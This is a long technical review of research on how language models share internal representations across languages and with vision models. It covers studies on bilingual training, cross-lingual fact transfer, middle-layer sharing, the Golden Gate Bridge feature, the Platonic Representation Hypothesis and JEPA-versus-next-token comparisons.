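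The 32 results are also not fully independent, because they rely on two averages, each from just three pairs of English-only runs. If those runs agreed unusually well, all 16 comparisons that use the average would come out too high. When both models had the same amount of English, the median excess was about as large as the standard deviation among the English-only comparisons. Mukherjee and colleagues also trained only one model per bilingual condition, so the direction in which a particular language moves "wedding dress" could be due to chance in that run.

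The effect, if it is real, was close to zero in the token embeddings and largest, on average, in the middle layers, where the other studies find the most sharing. We would expect this if Chinese text helps train the features that English uses, because it couldn't alter English features that were entirely separate. The languages could also be competing for the same weights, and the experiment doesn't distinguish these explanations. Cultural differences alone don't explain the result, since ordinary physical words such as body parts moved at least as much as words for customs and values.

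### A common part and a language part

Languages can therefore share a representation without having identical activations. As a rough approximation, we can write an activation in the middle layers as

$$h \approx m + l,$$

where $m$ depends on the meaning and $l$ on the language. Translations have similar values of $m$ and different values of $l$. Replacing $l$ changes the language of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer, while replacing part of $m$ changes the content in whichever language the prompt uses. This is the structure that was missing from the argument from prediction. It lets a model use one record of a fact and still predict that a Japanese sentence will continue in Japanese.

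The separation is imperfect. Determiners mostly have their own features in each language, and the results on bilingual training suggest that $m$ depends somewhat on which languages a model has learned. If English and Chinese speakers discuss a concept differently, the model's representation of it may fall between the two uses.

There is less evidence of shared representations for entities than for common words. The experiments on meaning used "small", "hot", the seasons and sentiment, all of which come up often in every widely spoken language. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet and the neuron that responds to "Paris" in several scripts suggest that models also share representations of famous places across languages. A more direct test would be to take the features for the Golden Gate Bridge from an English sentence, insert them into a Japanese sentence about the Brooklyn Bridge,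 and check whether the model gives the opening year as 1937 instead of 1883.

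## What makes training merge two languages or keep them separate

Multilingual models share many features between languages, but examining a finished model doesn't show why. Sharing may arise because storing each fact once saves space. To find the cause, researchers can train many models with the same objective, vary only the text, and see which ones merge the languages.

### Two artificial languages

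*Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (Blum, Filippova and colleagues, 2025) did this with invented people, each with a city and year of birth and of death. Each language is a set of sentence templates made of random words, usually five for each kind of fact. In one dataset, "Aaliyah Anderson was born in Sheffield" is "1922 cel 117 Aaliyah Anderson top Barcel Sheffield" in the first language and "Aaliyah Anderson hat Aust meet V from Wh Sheffield" in the second. The two languages share no template words, but names, cities and years are written the same way in both.

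Some facts appeared in both languages and the rest in only one. For each fact that appeared in only one language, the team left at least one template in that language, and every template in the other language, out of the training text. They could then test whether a model recalled the fact in a new wording in the same language and in the other language. They varied the share of facts that appeared in both languages from 0 to 30 percent and kept the total amount of text constant. The models were six-layer transformers with about 2 million parameters, trained to predict the next token.

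Every model recalled more than 99 percent of the facts within a language, but accuracy across languages ranged from 40 to 100 percent. Even 40 percent is far above guessing, since there are 100 cities and at least 20 possible years. Cross-language accuracy was higher when more facts appeared in both languages, but some transfer occurred even when none did.

### Measuring whether a model has merged them

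To see what the models had learned, Blum and colleagues compared their activations at the token just before the answer. If $X$ stands for a fact's sentences in one language and $Y$ for its sentences in the other, their unification score is

$$U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{sim}(X, Y)}{\text{sim}(X, X)}\right],$$

where sim is the average cosine similarity between the activations for the two sets of sentences, and the outer average runs over facts. Suppose two sentences about Anderson's birthplace have a similarity of 0.9 if they are in the same language and 0.45 if they are not. The score for that fact is then 0.5. A score of 1 means that changing the language makes no more difference than changing the template.

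Across training runs, the score had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy in the other language. A second version, which compares gradients instead of activations, measures whether two sentences would change the same weights. Its correlation was 0.94. These correlations don't prove that merging the representations causes the transfer, because models with more facts in both languages also had higher scores and better transfer. Blum and colleagues changed the training data but didn't edit the activations.

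Early in training, the models that later transferred poorly went through a phase in which sentences in the same language had similar representations even if they stated different facts. Models that later transferred well didn't go through this phase. The score can be misleading at the very start of training, when a model scores about 1 because it hasn't yet learned to distinguish anything, including the languages.

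### Why a model learns the language before the facts

Blum and colleagues give two reasons for the separation. One is that the language can be informative, meaning it helps predict the answer. Suppose two cities are equally common overall, but 70 percent of the sentences about Bern are in the first language and 70 percent of those about Madrid are in the second. Using the language lowers the loss from 1 bit to 0.88 bits for a model that doesn't yet know where anyone was born. Once the model has learned each person's birthplace, the language no longer helps, but by then it may already have shaped the representations. Zhao and Thrampoulidis found that models learn stronger patterns first, which suggests why this could happen.

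To test this explanation, the team took datasets with few or no facts in both languages and added facts about new people. In the balanced version, these additions made every city and year equally common in the two languages. In the imbalanced version, the team added the same number of facts, but put each one in the language that already mentioned its city or year more often. Models trained on the imbalanced version consistently transferred worst. Balancing improved transfer even when no fact appeared in both languages.

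This may also explain why one of their models transferred years perfectly but not cities. A dataset has about 1,000 people, so an average city has 10 births and an average birth year has 50. If chance decides the language of each fact, the share in one language typically differs from half by 16 percentage points for a city and 7 for a year, so the language would be a better clue to the city than to the year. Blum and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

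The other reason is that the language can be extractable, or easy to recognise. When each word is a token, nearly every template word identifies the language. The team made recognition harder by using single characters as tokens, so a model has to combine several to tell which language it is reading. In one version all the templates were in lowercase, and in another the second language was in capitals, which makes the languages easy to tell apart again. With the same share of facts in both languages, the lowercase version gave the best transfer.

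Several other changes help to narrow down the cause.

| Change to the experiment | Effect on transfer between languages |
|---|---|
| More templates per language, none of which reveals the language by its tokens | Much better |
| Ten times as many facts | No improvement |
| Ten times as much training | No improvement |
| A tenth of the parameters, or ten times as many | Little difference |
| A weaker or stronger penalty on large weights | Little difference |

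The smallest models did not merge languages more often than larger ones, which counts somewhat against the idea that models merge languages mainly because they lack space. However, even the smallest may have had enough room for a few thousand facts, in which case the experiment did not test this idea.

All these models were trained on the same objective and predicted almost perfectly within each language, yet some merged the languages and others kept them apart. Accurate prediction in each language therefore doesn't determine whether a model forms a unified representation. In these experiments, the outcome depended mainly on the data and how the tokenizer divided it.

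### An easy case for merging

The artificial languages make merging unusually easy. The next token is "Sheffield" after either of the sentences about Anderson's birth, so by Dalla Riva's analysis a model could merge the two contexts without predicting any worse, which it could not do with English and Japanese sentences about a bridge. Some of these models still failed to merge them, so training does not always merge contexts that an ideal predictor could.

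The shared names can also act as anchors that link the two languages. When a model learns Aaliyah Anderson's birthplace in one language, her name has exactly the same tokens in the other, so the model never has to learn that two different names refer to one person. Blum and colleagues say that their main findings don't depend on the shared spelling. That may be true of the two reasons they give for separation, but the experiment can't show whether a model would connect "Golden Gate Bridge" with its Japanese name.

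They also looked for the same effects in four existing language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. For each model, they measured how many tokens English shares with other languages and how consistently the model answers factual questions in English and each of those languages. The correlation between the two measures averaged 0.69. But when they replaced English with other languages, token overlap explained nearly all the variation for French and almost none for Japanese or Chinese. Token overlap both makes a language harder to recognise and provides more anchors, so these correlations can't separate the two effects.

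### Concepts that merge late in training

Text in a real corpus is far more varied, and the languages can take much longer to merge. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (Riemenschneider and Frank, 2025) examined copies of the multilingual model BLOOM saved at different points in its pretraining. The researchers took 200 concepts, such as "house" and "earthquake", and collected English sentences with and without each one, along with machine translations. For every concept and language, they listed the 500 MLP neurons whose activity best predicted whether a sentence contained the concept.

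Early in training, the lists of top neurons for different languages had little in common. By the end, two languages shared on average roughly 83 of their top 500 neurons in the 560-million-parameter version of BLOOM. Most of the overlap was in the middle layers.

The neurons also changed what the model wrote. The researchers took the 500 neurons for a concept such as "earthquake", identified using Spanish sentences, held them at their typical values, and let the model write without a prompt. After 10,000 training steps, the model mostly wrote about the chosen concept in Spanish, but after 400,000 steps it mostly did so in English. The neurons had therefore come to affect the topic without determining the language. The model seems to have defaulted to its most common languages, since neurons identified using Swahili sentences never led to Swahili text.

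BLOOM at first represented concepts separately in each language and later partly merged them, whereas in the small models early separation predicted a lasting failure to transfer. One possible reason is that a large corpus keeps supplying new evidence that two words have the same meaning, while the small models repeatedly saw the same few templates. Another difference is that the BLOOM study examined concepts such as "earthquake", which appears in many documents, while the small-model study examined facts such as a person's birthplace, which may appear in only one.

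Riemenschneider and Frank attribute the merging to compression. They propose that a model memorises each language separately until it runs short of space, then replaces the duplicates with a shared representation. The timing is consistent with this, but they didn't vary the amount of space while keeping everything else the same. Five sixths of the top neurons also still differed between languages, so any compression was far from complete.

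### Do translations in the training text help?

Translated sentences seem like the most direct way to teach a model that two languages describe the same things. If a Finnish sentence follows its English original, the model can attend to the English words when predicting the Finnish ones. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (Leino and Tiedemann, 2026) tests how much this helps. It compares four models of 1.4 billion parameters, each trained on 200 billion tokens, about 80 percent English and 20 percent Finnish. Pairs of translated sentences made up 0, 1, 2 or 5 percent of the text, depending on the model.

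The four finished models shared representations between English and Finnish to about the same degree. One measure was the correlation between the activations for English sentences and those for their Finnish translations, after allowing for linear transformations. It peaked at about 0.7 in every model, far above the values for an untrained model or for mismatched sentences. The model trained without translation pairs had 50,716 neurons that barely distinguished the two languages, and the model trained with 5 percent translation pairs had 50,696.

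The translation pairs may have had some effect early on. Leino and Tiedemann pushed the models' activations from English towards Finnish and had another model rate how well the Finnish text continued an English story. During the first 20,000 of about 95,000 training steps, the model trained on the most pairs lost the least coherence. Models trained on translation pairs also ended up with somewhat fewer language-specific neurons.

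This result can be consistent with the artificial-language experiment, where stating more facts in both languages clearly improved transfer, because the two experiments changed different things. Blum and colleagues stated the same fact in separate training examples in each language, and never put a sentence next to its translation. Leino and Tiedemann's model without translation pairs still read about many of the same people, places and events in both languages. It may also have read many sentences and their translations separately, since all four models drew 5 percent of their text from the translation collections. Their experiment shows that putting translations side by side adds little when a model already has this other text. It doesn't show that languages merge without any link between them, and the researchers didn't test whether facts transfer.

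### Facts that stay in one language

Facts about particular people and places bear more directly on the question of entities. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tracked how well OLMo-7B, a model trained mostly on English, recalled 1,197 facts in 12 languages over the course of its training. Recall in English reached about 80 percent after 50,000 steps and hardly improved afterwards. Recall in most other languages remained well below that, so the model often couldn't recall a fact in another language even when it could in English.

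How often a fact appeared in the corpus explained most of the pattern. For each language, the researchers counted the documents that mention both parts of a fact, such as France and Paris, in that language's spelling. After 400,000 training steps, the probability of recall correlated at 0.93 with the logarithm of this count.

To find exceptions, Liu and colleagues chose the frequency cutoff for each language that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it didn't. In the languages other than English, the model recalled between 134 and 384 facts below the cutoff. Liu and colleagues attribute most of these to transfer from English, partly because the model's representations of these facts were closer to those of their English versions than its representations of the rare facts it got wrong were.

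This may overstate the transfer. Many of the facts below the cutoff concern a country's continent or a person's religion, which a model can guess because there are few possible answers. Some cutoffs are also high. In Arabic the cutoff was 3,485 documents, so a fact could appear in 3,000 and still count as rare, though the model could have learned it directly.

The script mattered more than the language family. Turkish, which is unrelated to English but uses the Latin alphabet, kept improving for longer than Greek, which is related but has its own alphabet. This is consistent with the idea that a model keeps languages separate when they are easy to tell apart, but also with the simpler explanation that names often have the same spelling in languages with the same alphabet.

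Removing documents from the training data gives better evidence of where a model learned a fact than counting them, which can't prove the source. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) took a model of 572 million parameters trained on English and trained it further on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, with some English mixed in so that it wouldn't forget what it had learned. They removed evidence for 500 facts from the Persian text, such as that Albert Einstein died in Princeton. One version of the text left out every sentence that mentioned both Einstein and Princeton, and a stricter version left out every sentence that mentioned Einstein.

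To test a fact, they compared the model's probabilities for five versions of a Persian sentence, only one of them true. The wrong answers were close to the right one, such as a country's largest other city in place of its capital. When they used random wrong answers instead, transfer looked much better, because a model can match a Persian name with an Iranian city without knowing where the person was born.

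Most of the facts the model had learned in English didn't transfer to Persian once every mention of the subject was removed and the harder answers were in place. Facts about Persian people and places transferred worst, and their subjects were also far rarer in the English text. Removing only the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact didn't stop the model from learning it in Persian, so studies that use this milder method may mistake direct learning for transfer.

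The strict test also has a drawback. Removing every mention of Einstein removes the Persian spelling of his name, which shares no letters with the English one. The model might have a good record for Einstein but fail the test because nothing in the Persian text connects his name to that record. Blum and colleagues' models did not have this problem because the names were spelled the same in both languages.

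The results for OLMo and Persian fit poorly with the prediction that a model can usually use a fact in one language after learning it in another. They fit better with the other two views, in which facts transfer mainly where shared words or familiar translations connect the languages. However, both models are small by current standards, and OLMo's training data contained little non-English text.

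### Why translations look alike in the middle layers

In BLOOM and the English–Finnish models, the languages shared most in the middle layers, as they did in the finished models from earlier studies. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain this in *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* by assuming that sentences have a hidden hierarchy. Its upper levels contain the meaning, which languages share, and its lower levels contain the words and grammar, which differ.

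They turn this assumption into an artificial language called the random hierarchy model. Each sentence starts as a single symbol, which a rule replaces with two others. Further rules replace each of those with two more, and so on down to the tokens. The main experiments have four levels of rules, so every sentence has $2^4 = 16$ tokens. Each level has 16 possible symbols, and each symbol has four possible rules. No two symbols can produce the same pair, so a reader who knows the rules can work back from a pair to the symbol that produced it.

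Two languages in this model use the same upper rules but different lower ones. For example, both might replace the symbol R with A and B, but one then writes A as "k m" and the other as "7 3". To translate a sentence, the researchers keep the upper part of its hierarchy and regenerate the lower part with the other language's rules. The two sentences share no tokens, but they have the same symbols above the point where the languages diverge.

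For such a language, we know the best possible way to predict the next token. The procedure, belief propagation, has two stages:

1. It works upwards from the tokens so far. They give a probability for each symbol one level up, those probabilities give others for the next level, and so on.
2. It works downwards towards the next token. The upper symbols show what kind of symbol should come next, and each lower level makes the prediction more specific.

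Doshi and colleagues suppose that each layer of a network carries out one of these steps. If $\mathbf{u}^{(\ell)}$ lists the probabilities of the symbols at level $\ell$, then on the way up layer $k$ contains

$$\mathbf{h}^{(k)} = \big[\mathbf{u}^{(1)}, \mathbf{u}^{(2)}, \dots, \mathbf{u}^{(k)}\big].$$

The early layers contain only symbols that belong to one language, so translations look unrelated there. The middle layers add the symbols that both languages share. The last layers return to the symbols of one language to predict its next token. Translations should therefore be most similar in the middle layers, but not identical, because the network still needs its lower-level results to return to one language.

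Transformers trained on these languages behaved much as the theory predicts. Translations were more similar when the languages shared more levels and when there was more training data, and less similar when one of the languages was rare.

Each layer of a real model repeats much of the previous one. If we subtract the part that a linear formula can predict from the previous layer, the remainder should be mostly newly computed information, which is more abstract at higher layers. The theory therefore also predicts that these remainders are more alike across languages than the full activations. Doshi and colleagues found this in most layers of Mistral 7B and OLMo-3-7B, using English sentences with Romanian or Polish translations. This result supports the theory more than the peak in the middle layers does, since that peak was already known and the theory was designed to explain it.

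However, the theory assumes that the two languages share their upper levels. It explains how a predictor would discover this common structure, but evidence that real languages share such a structure has to come from elsewhere.

### The same shape in different coordinates

Two languages can have representations of the same shape without sharing any directions. For example, the circles of months in English and Chinese could have no directions in common. Doshi and colleagues call a shared shape "similarity" and shared directions "alignment". Transfer requires alignment, because the later layers have to use the same directions whichever language the text is in.

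The researchers tested for alignment by training a linear probe to recognise a shared symbol in one language and applying it to the other. When the two languages never appeared in the same sentence, the probe didn't transfer well, however much data the model had, although the two languages' representations still had similar shapes.

The probe did transfer when the researchers mixed the languages within sentences and the training set was large enough. They replaced each part of a sentence with its equivalent in the other language with probability $\epsilon$, and the training set size needed for transfer was proportional to $1/\epsilon$. Replacing 1 percent of the parts instead of 10 percent therefore requires about ten times as many sentences.

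This helps reconcile the earlier results. The random hierarchy languages share no tokens, so without mixed sentences nothing makes a model use the same directions for both. Blum and colleagues' languages share names, cities and years, which would explain why some facts transferred even when no fact appeared in both languages. English and Finnish web text also shares names and numerals, and may contain enough mixed-language text to align the two languages without translation pairs.

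The correlation of about 0.7 in the English–Finnish study allows for linear transformations, so it would be high even if each language had its own directions. The experiment in which the researchers pushed English stories into Finnish is better evidence of alignment, because the continuations were usually still related to the story, including those from the model trained without translation pairs.

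### Models that know only one language

If the shape comes from the text, separately trained models should also develop it. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) compared models each trained on its own single-language corpus. They used nine languages, which form 36 pairs. Each model had 125 million parameters and was trained on about 1,000 megabytes of text.

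For each pair, they ran translated sentences through the two models and measured how closely the pattern of similarities among the sentences matched. The measure runs from 0 to 1 and ignores rotation. In the last layer, it averaged 0.78 on one standard set of translations, compared with 0.17 for randomly paired sentences. It increased with the amount of training data and was higher for related languages, at 0.82 for English and German and 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic. Five larger models from different research groups averaged 0.71, so the result doesn't depend on a shared design.

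Next, Zhou and colleagues looked for a way to convert one model's activations into the other's. If the rows of $X$ are the activations for sentences in one model and the rows of $Y$ are those for the translations in the other, they found the rotation (or reflection)

$$W^\star = \arg\min_{W^\top W = I} \|XW - Y\|^2.$$

The condition $W^\top W = I$ lets $W$ rotate the set of points but not stretch or bend it. They fitted $W$ on about 4,000 translated sentences and tested it on about 1,000 others. The nearest sentence in the other model was the correct translation 88.7 percent of the time after rotation, compared with 0.2 percent without it. More flexible transformations found fewer correct translations, so the main difference between the models seems to be the orientation of their coordinates.

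They then tried moving facts from one model to another. For example, they gave the English model a prompt about the capital of France, took its activations at "France", rotated them and inserted them into a German model at the name of a different country. These swaps made the source country's answer, here "Paris", more likely in 85 percent of cases. Across five target languages, including Japanese and Chinese, the figure ranged from 66 to 85 percent. Random activations with similar statistics gave about 50 percent. Inserting the target model's own activations for the source country gave 76 to 98 percent, roughly the best result one could expect.

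This counts as a success if the inserted country's capital becomes even slightly more likely, even if another answer remains far more probable. That is a weaker result than the abstract's claim that the intervention "flips the prediction" in most cases. For each language, the team also reported the starting layer that gave the clearest contrast with the controls. Still, the rotation came from ordinary sentences and had no special information about capitals, so its success suggests that the models arrange countries in similar ways.

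The evidence on layers is mixed. Correct translations were easiest to find in the middle layers, as the random hierarchy theory predicts, but the overall similarity measure was nearly the same in every layer. Some English may have entered the other corpora, but the researchers found at most 0.1 percent, or up to about a megabyte of text. They consider this too little to explain the results, and it seems unlikely to have produced such close agreement between all 36 pairs.

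These models were trained separately, so saving space can't explain why their representations have the same shape. The texts they learned from must have a similar structure, which each model learns by predicting text in its own language. But each model uses its own directions, and Zhou and colleagues needed thousands of translated sentences to find the rotation between them. The result also doesn't show whether the models represent entities or only word statistics, because, as Zhou and colleagues point out, earlier researchers had already matched plain word vectors from different languages with a rotation.

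## Text and images: do separately trained models agree?

A photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge contains no words, so a model can't link it to the name through shared spelling. If an internal state responds to both the photograph and the name, it must depend on something other than the surface form of the input. Claude 3 Sonnet has a feature that responds to both, but it learned from images as well as text. Researchers compare language models trained only on text with vision models trained only on images to find out what text alone contributes.

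### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues found the feature in the largest of their three sparse autoencoders. Nearly all the texts that activate it most strongly refer to the bridge. The team gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after deleting any English in parentheses. In every example they showed, this feature had the highest average activation of all the features in the autoencoder. It also responded to a photograph of the bridge.

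The feature also affects what the model writes. When the researchers held it at ten times its maximum value and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic reports that the features with the most similar directions include ones for Alcatraz Island, the Golden State Warriors, the 1906 earthquake and *Vertigo*, a Hitchcock film set in San Francisco. These subjects all often appear in the same texts as the bridge, as the word-statistics view predicts. But the model has separate features for them, not just one for San Francisco.

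The team trained the autoencoder only on activations from text, so nothing in its training could have linked images to text. The feature's response to photographs is therefore good evidence that images and text share a direction inside Claude. But it doesn't show that Claude learned this direction from text alone, because Claude's training also included images, and captions on photographs of the bridge could have connected the two.

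### Most of the feature's activations are weak

A blog post, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects to naming the feature after the bridge. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the text matched the description for about 1,000 of the feature's activations. The post points out that the rating at the median activation was "irrelevant". It estimates from the graph that the name fits fewer than 10 percent of the activations, and compares using the name to calling water "the drowning liquid".

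One reply to the post argues that activations should be weighted by strength, because removing weak ones does less damage to the model's predictions. For example, suppose a feature is active 100 times, 8 times at strength 10 on texts about the bridge and 92 times at strength 0.5 on other texts. Only 8 percent of the activations concern the bridge, but they make up 63 percent of the total strength (80 of 126 units). The reply concedes that the weak activations still have some effect.

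Templeton and colleagues say that the feature also activates weakly on similar bridges, other monuments and other San Francisco landmarks. They suggest this may be because the model uses low values for related ideas or for uncertainty, the autoencoder separates features badly, or overlapping directions interfere with each other. The feature therefore represents the bridge only above some threshold, and we can infer little from a low value about whether the text concerns the bridge.

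The post also proposes searching a large body of text for the exact words "Golden Gate Bridge" and counting how often the feature fails to respond. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that they had difficulty measuring how reliably a feature responds to the texts it is supposed to match. Their Wikipedia sentences are a useful check, but the first sentence of an encyclopedia article refers to its subject unusually clearly.

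### Comparing neighbours

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a much broader claim, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They argued that as networks grow and learn from more data, their representations converge on a shared representation of reality, whether they learn from text, images or sound. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of objects. On this view, text and photographs are like shadows of the same world, and a network that learns enough from either will represent that world in the same way.

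We can't compare the activations of two separately trained networks directly, because each has its own coordinates and may have a different number of dimensions. Huh and colleagues compared neighbours instead. They took a set of captioned pictures, gave the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and checked whether items that were close together in one model were also close together in the other. If $\mathcal{N}_k^{a}(i)$ is the set of the $k$ items nearest to item $i$ in one model and $\mathcal{N}_k^{b}(i)$ is the same set in the other, the score for that item is

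$$s_i = \frac{|\mathcal{N}_k^{a}(i) \cap \mathcal{N}_k^{b}(i)|}{k},$$

and the mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average over all the items.

Suppose the set contains the Golden Gate Bridge, the Brooklyn Bridge, Alcatraz, the Eiffel Tower, a ferry and a red crane, and that $k$ is 2. The vision model might place the photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge nearest to the Brooklyn Bridge and the Eiffel Tower, which are also large structures with a lot of visible metal. The language model might place its caption nearest to the Brooklyn Bridge and Alcatraz. The two models' choices share one neighbour out of two, so the score is 0.5. That is only slightly above the average score of 0.4 from choosing two of the other five items at random.

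Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. They used the ten nearest neighbours, so chance would give a score of about 0.01. The language models scored higher than this, and better language models scored higher than worse ones.

### A hundred thousand closer neighbours

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the comparison with far more items. They mainly used DINOv2, a vision model that learns from images without captions or labels, and OpenLlama, a language model with 3 billion parameters. With the original 1,024 pairs and ten neighbours, the score was 0.135, so the two models shared about 1.4 of their ten neighbours on average.

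The researchers then kept the same 1,024 pairs as starting points but looked for their neighbours among 15 million pairs. The score fell to 0.008. When they counted only the nearest neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Random neighbours would overlap less than one time in a million, so the models still agree far more often than chance, but a given picture and its caption nearly always have different neighbours.

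With 1,024 items, two models may match an item to the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. If the set contains only three cars, a picture of a car and its caption will probably both be near the other two. With millions of items, the models can produce different matches that are both reasonable. The vision model can match the picture to a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model can match the caption to one about the same make of car.

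A larger set makes the test harder for any two models, so Koepke and colleagues also compared models of the same kind. Two sizes of OpenLlama, or DINOv2 paired with another vision model, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets. The larger number of items therefore doesn't fully explain the low score for text and images.

The agreement score stays about as high as in the small set if the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the set. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1 percent, so the researchers also compared neighbourhoods of 150,000 items in the set of 15 million. The results suggest that text and vision models agree about which broad region an item belongs to, such as vehicles or buildings, but not about what it most resembles within that region. The original test could measure only the broad agreement because its set was so small.

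### Several captions for one picture

The score also assumes that each picture has exactly one caption. To see how much this matters, Koepke and colleagues used a dataset with 11 generated captions for each real image and another with 12 generated images for each description. As they added images for each description, a picture's nearest neighbours were increasingly other pictures of the same description, while a description's neighbours still had to be descriptions of something else. Agreement fell, even though they had adjusted the score to accept any item from the right source.

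Koepke and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the score, not a failure of the models. A version of the score that adapts neighbourhood size to local crowding stayed stable. This matters for entities because one bridge can have any number of photographs and descriptions, and a measure that penalises a model for placing them together reveals little about unification.

### Do better language models agree more with vision?

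If predicting text well requires a picture of the world, better language models should agree more with vision models. Koepke and colleagues tested this on 55 language models with the original 1,024 pairs. For the newer models, the result depended on how they measured "better". When they used tests of science questions, general knowledge, arithmetic and logic, agreement with DINOv2 levelled off. The line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement less accurately than the newer models' average did. This was also true when they kept only base models, so instruction tuning isn't the explanation.

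When the researchers measured quality by how well models predict Wikipedia text, the old trend partly continued among the newer models, explaining 49 percent of the variance. This measure is more relevant here because a model's arithmetic score may improve for reasons unrelated to describing the world. But the trend holds only for broad neighbourhoods. When they compared the ten nearest neighbours among a million pairs, better models no longer agreed more with vision models. The trend returned when they compared the nearest 1 percent.

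All these comparisons used DINOv2 for the images, so the levelling off could partly reflect that model's limits. However, it also appeared with the larger versions of DINOv2.

### What the two kinds of model arrange differently

One obvious explanation for the disagreement is that captions leave out information. A caption such as "a red car in a street" omits the camera angle, so no language model could recover it. Koepke and colleagues tested this explanation on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories, using captions of different lengths written by Google's Gemini. Longer captions increased the agreement between text and vision models, but only up to about 100 to 250 words, where it was still well below the agreement between two vision models.

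Koepke and colleagues also looked at which parts of the representations agreed. For each model, they listed the distances between all pairs of images or captions, then correlated the two lists. When they kept only the three strongest patterns in each model, the correlation between text and vision was 0.75. Adding the weaker patterns lowered it to 0.55. Each model's own arrangement depended on these weaker patterns, so they weren't noise. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

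Their other results suggest that, with detailed captions, text and vision models also agree about a good deal within a category, though not as much as two vision models do. Over all the images, the correlation between text and vision models was 51 to 58 percent of the correlation between vision models. Within a single category, the figure rose to between 77 and 85 percent. If the models disagreed mostly about details within categories, we would expect the figure to fall.

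Language models from different families agreed almost perfectly about the captions within a category, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. The local-rules view predicts that text and image models will agree on broad categories but not on particulars, but it gives no obvious reason why separate sets of rules, each learned from different text, would match so closely. It seems more likely that language models share a consistent fine structure that reflects how people describe things, which differs from how things look.

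### Why next-token prediction keeps the wording

Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, argue that next-token prediction is a poor way to reach a shared representation. They compare it with joint-embedding predictive architectures, or JEPAs, which LeCun has long promoted as an alternative. A JEPA doesn't predict tokens or pixels. It learns from pairs of inputs that are supposed to show the same thing, and tries to give both the same vector. In the simplest case, the loss is

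$$\mathcal{L}(f) = \mathbb{E}\,\|f(x) - f(x')\|^2 + \Omega(f),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the two inputs and $f$ is the network. The term $\Omega$ prevents the network from giving every input the same vector, which would otherwise be a perfect solution.

What the network learns depends on which inputs are paired. Suppose two people caption the same photograph. One writes "an orange bridge in the fog" and the other "the Golden Gate on a grey morning". The captions share almost no wording, so a network that gives them the same vector has to rely on what they describe. Balestriero and LeCun call such pairs good views. They call two parts of one caption bad views, because the network can match them partly by the writer's style and choice of words.

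Under certain conditions, a text network and an image network would provably learn the same representation, except for a rotation. The proof assumes that text and images both represent the same set of underlying scenes, that neither loses any information about a scene, and that the training pairs connect the same scenes in both. The two networks then face the same mathematical problem in different notation, so they have the same solutions. A further condition makes the solution unique up to rotation. No real caption contains everything in a photograph, so the theorem describes an ideal case.

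To apply this to language models, they split the next-token loss into two terms:

$$-\log p(y \mid c) = -\langle h(c), w_y \rangle + \log \sum_v e^{\langle h(c), w_v \rangle}.$$

Here $h(c)$ is the model's vector for the text so far, $w_y$ is the unembedding vector of the next token, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The first term pulls the vector for the text towards the vector for its continuation, and the second stops the model from giving every token a high score. This has the same form as the JEPA loss, with a piece of text and its continuation as the pair.

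A text and its continuation share an author, style and vocabulary as well as a subject. Someone who writes "colour" in one sentence will probably not write "color" in the next, so keeping track of the spelling improves prediction. No photograph contains the spelling, so a vision model has nothing to match it with. Translations pose the same problem for the argument from prediction, because a good predictor has to remember which language it is reading. Balestriero and LeCun say their theorem about bad views doesn't strictly cover next-token prediction, so they treat that method's disadvantage as a hypothesis to test.

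### Captions of the same photograph

The researchers began with 29,000 photographs from Flickr, each with five captions by different people. They used several methods to train text networks, each with 33 million parameters, on the same captions. None of the text networks received any images. The table gives the ten-neighbour score on 1,000 new photographs, first with a small image network that the researchers trained themselves and then with DINOv2. Guessing would score 0.01.

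| How the text network learned | Score with the small image network | Score with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| JEPA on different captions of one photograph | 0.062 | 0.232 |
| JEPA on parts of a single caption | 0.047 | 0.132 |
| Next-token prediction on single captions | 0.042 | 0.122 |
| Next-token prediction on two captions of one photograph, one after the other | 0.043 | 0.132 |

Because every photograph had five captions, Balestriero and LeCun could also estimate how much of each network's representation depended on the scene and how much on the wording. In the 32 strongest directions, the scene accounted for 80 percent in the JEPA trained on different captions and 61 percent in the next-token model. This supports their explanation, though the next-token model's representation still depended mostly on the scene in those directions.

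The last row of the table controls for an advantage of the JEPA in the first row that is unrelated to its loss. The researchers told the JEPA which captions belong to the same photograph. They gave the next-token model the same information by placing two such captions next to each other, but its scores hardly improved. After reading the first caption, the model still has to predict the exact words of the second, so it can't ignore the wording. Leino and Tiedemann found something similar with English and Finnish, where placing translations side by side did little to increase sharing.

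### 21.6 million samples against 900 million

The larger experiments used descriptions of up to 940 million web images. Each image came with the text its website supplied and two longer captions that another model generated. Balestriero and LeCun compared networks with 109 million parameters on the original Wikipedia test. The JEPA scored 0.109 after 21.6 million training samples, and a next-token model trained on texts from the same collection scored 0.111 after 900 million. They conclude that next-token prediction needs 42 times as many samples.

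This ratio may be too high. The researchers tested the next-token model only at the end of its training, so it might have reached 0.111 much earlier. Counting tokens instead of samples also reduces the ratio to 14, because each JEPA sample contains three texts. Comparing models after the same number of samples avoids the first problem. After 21.6 million samples, a smaller JEPA scored 0.108 and a next-token model of the same size scored 0.071.

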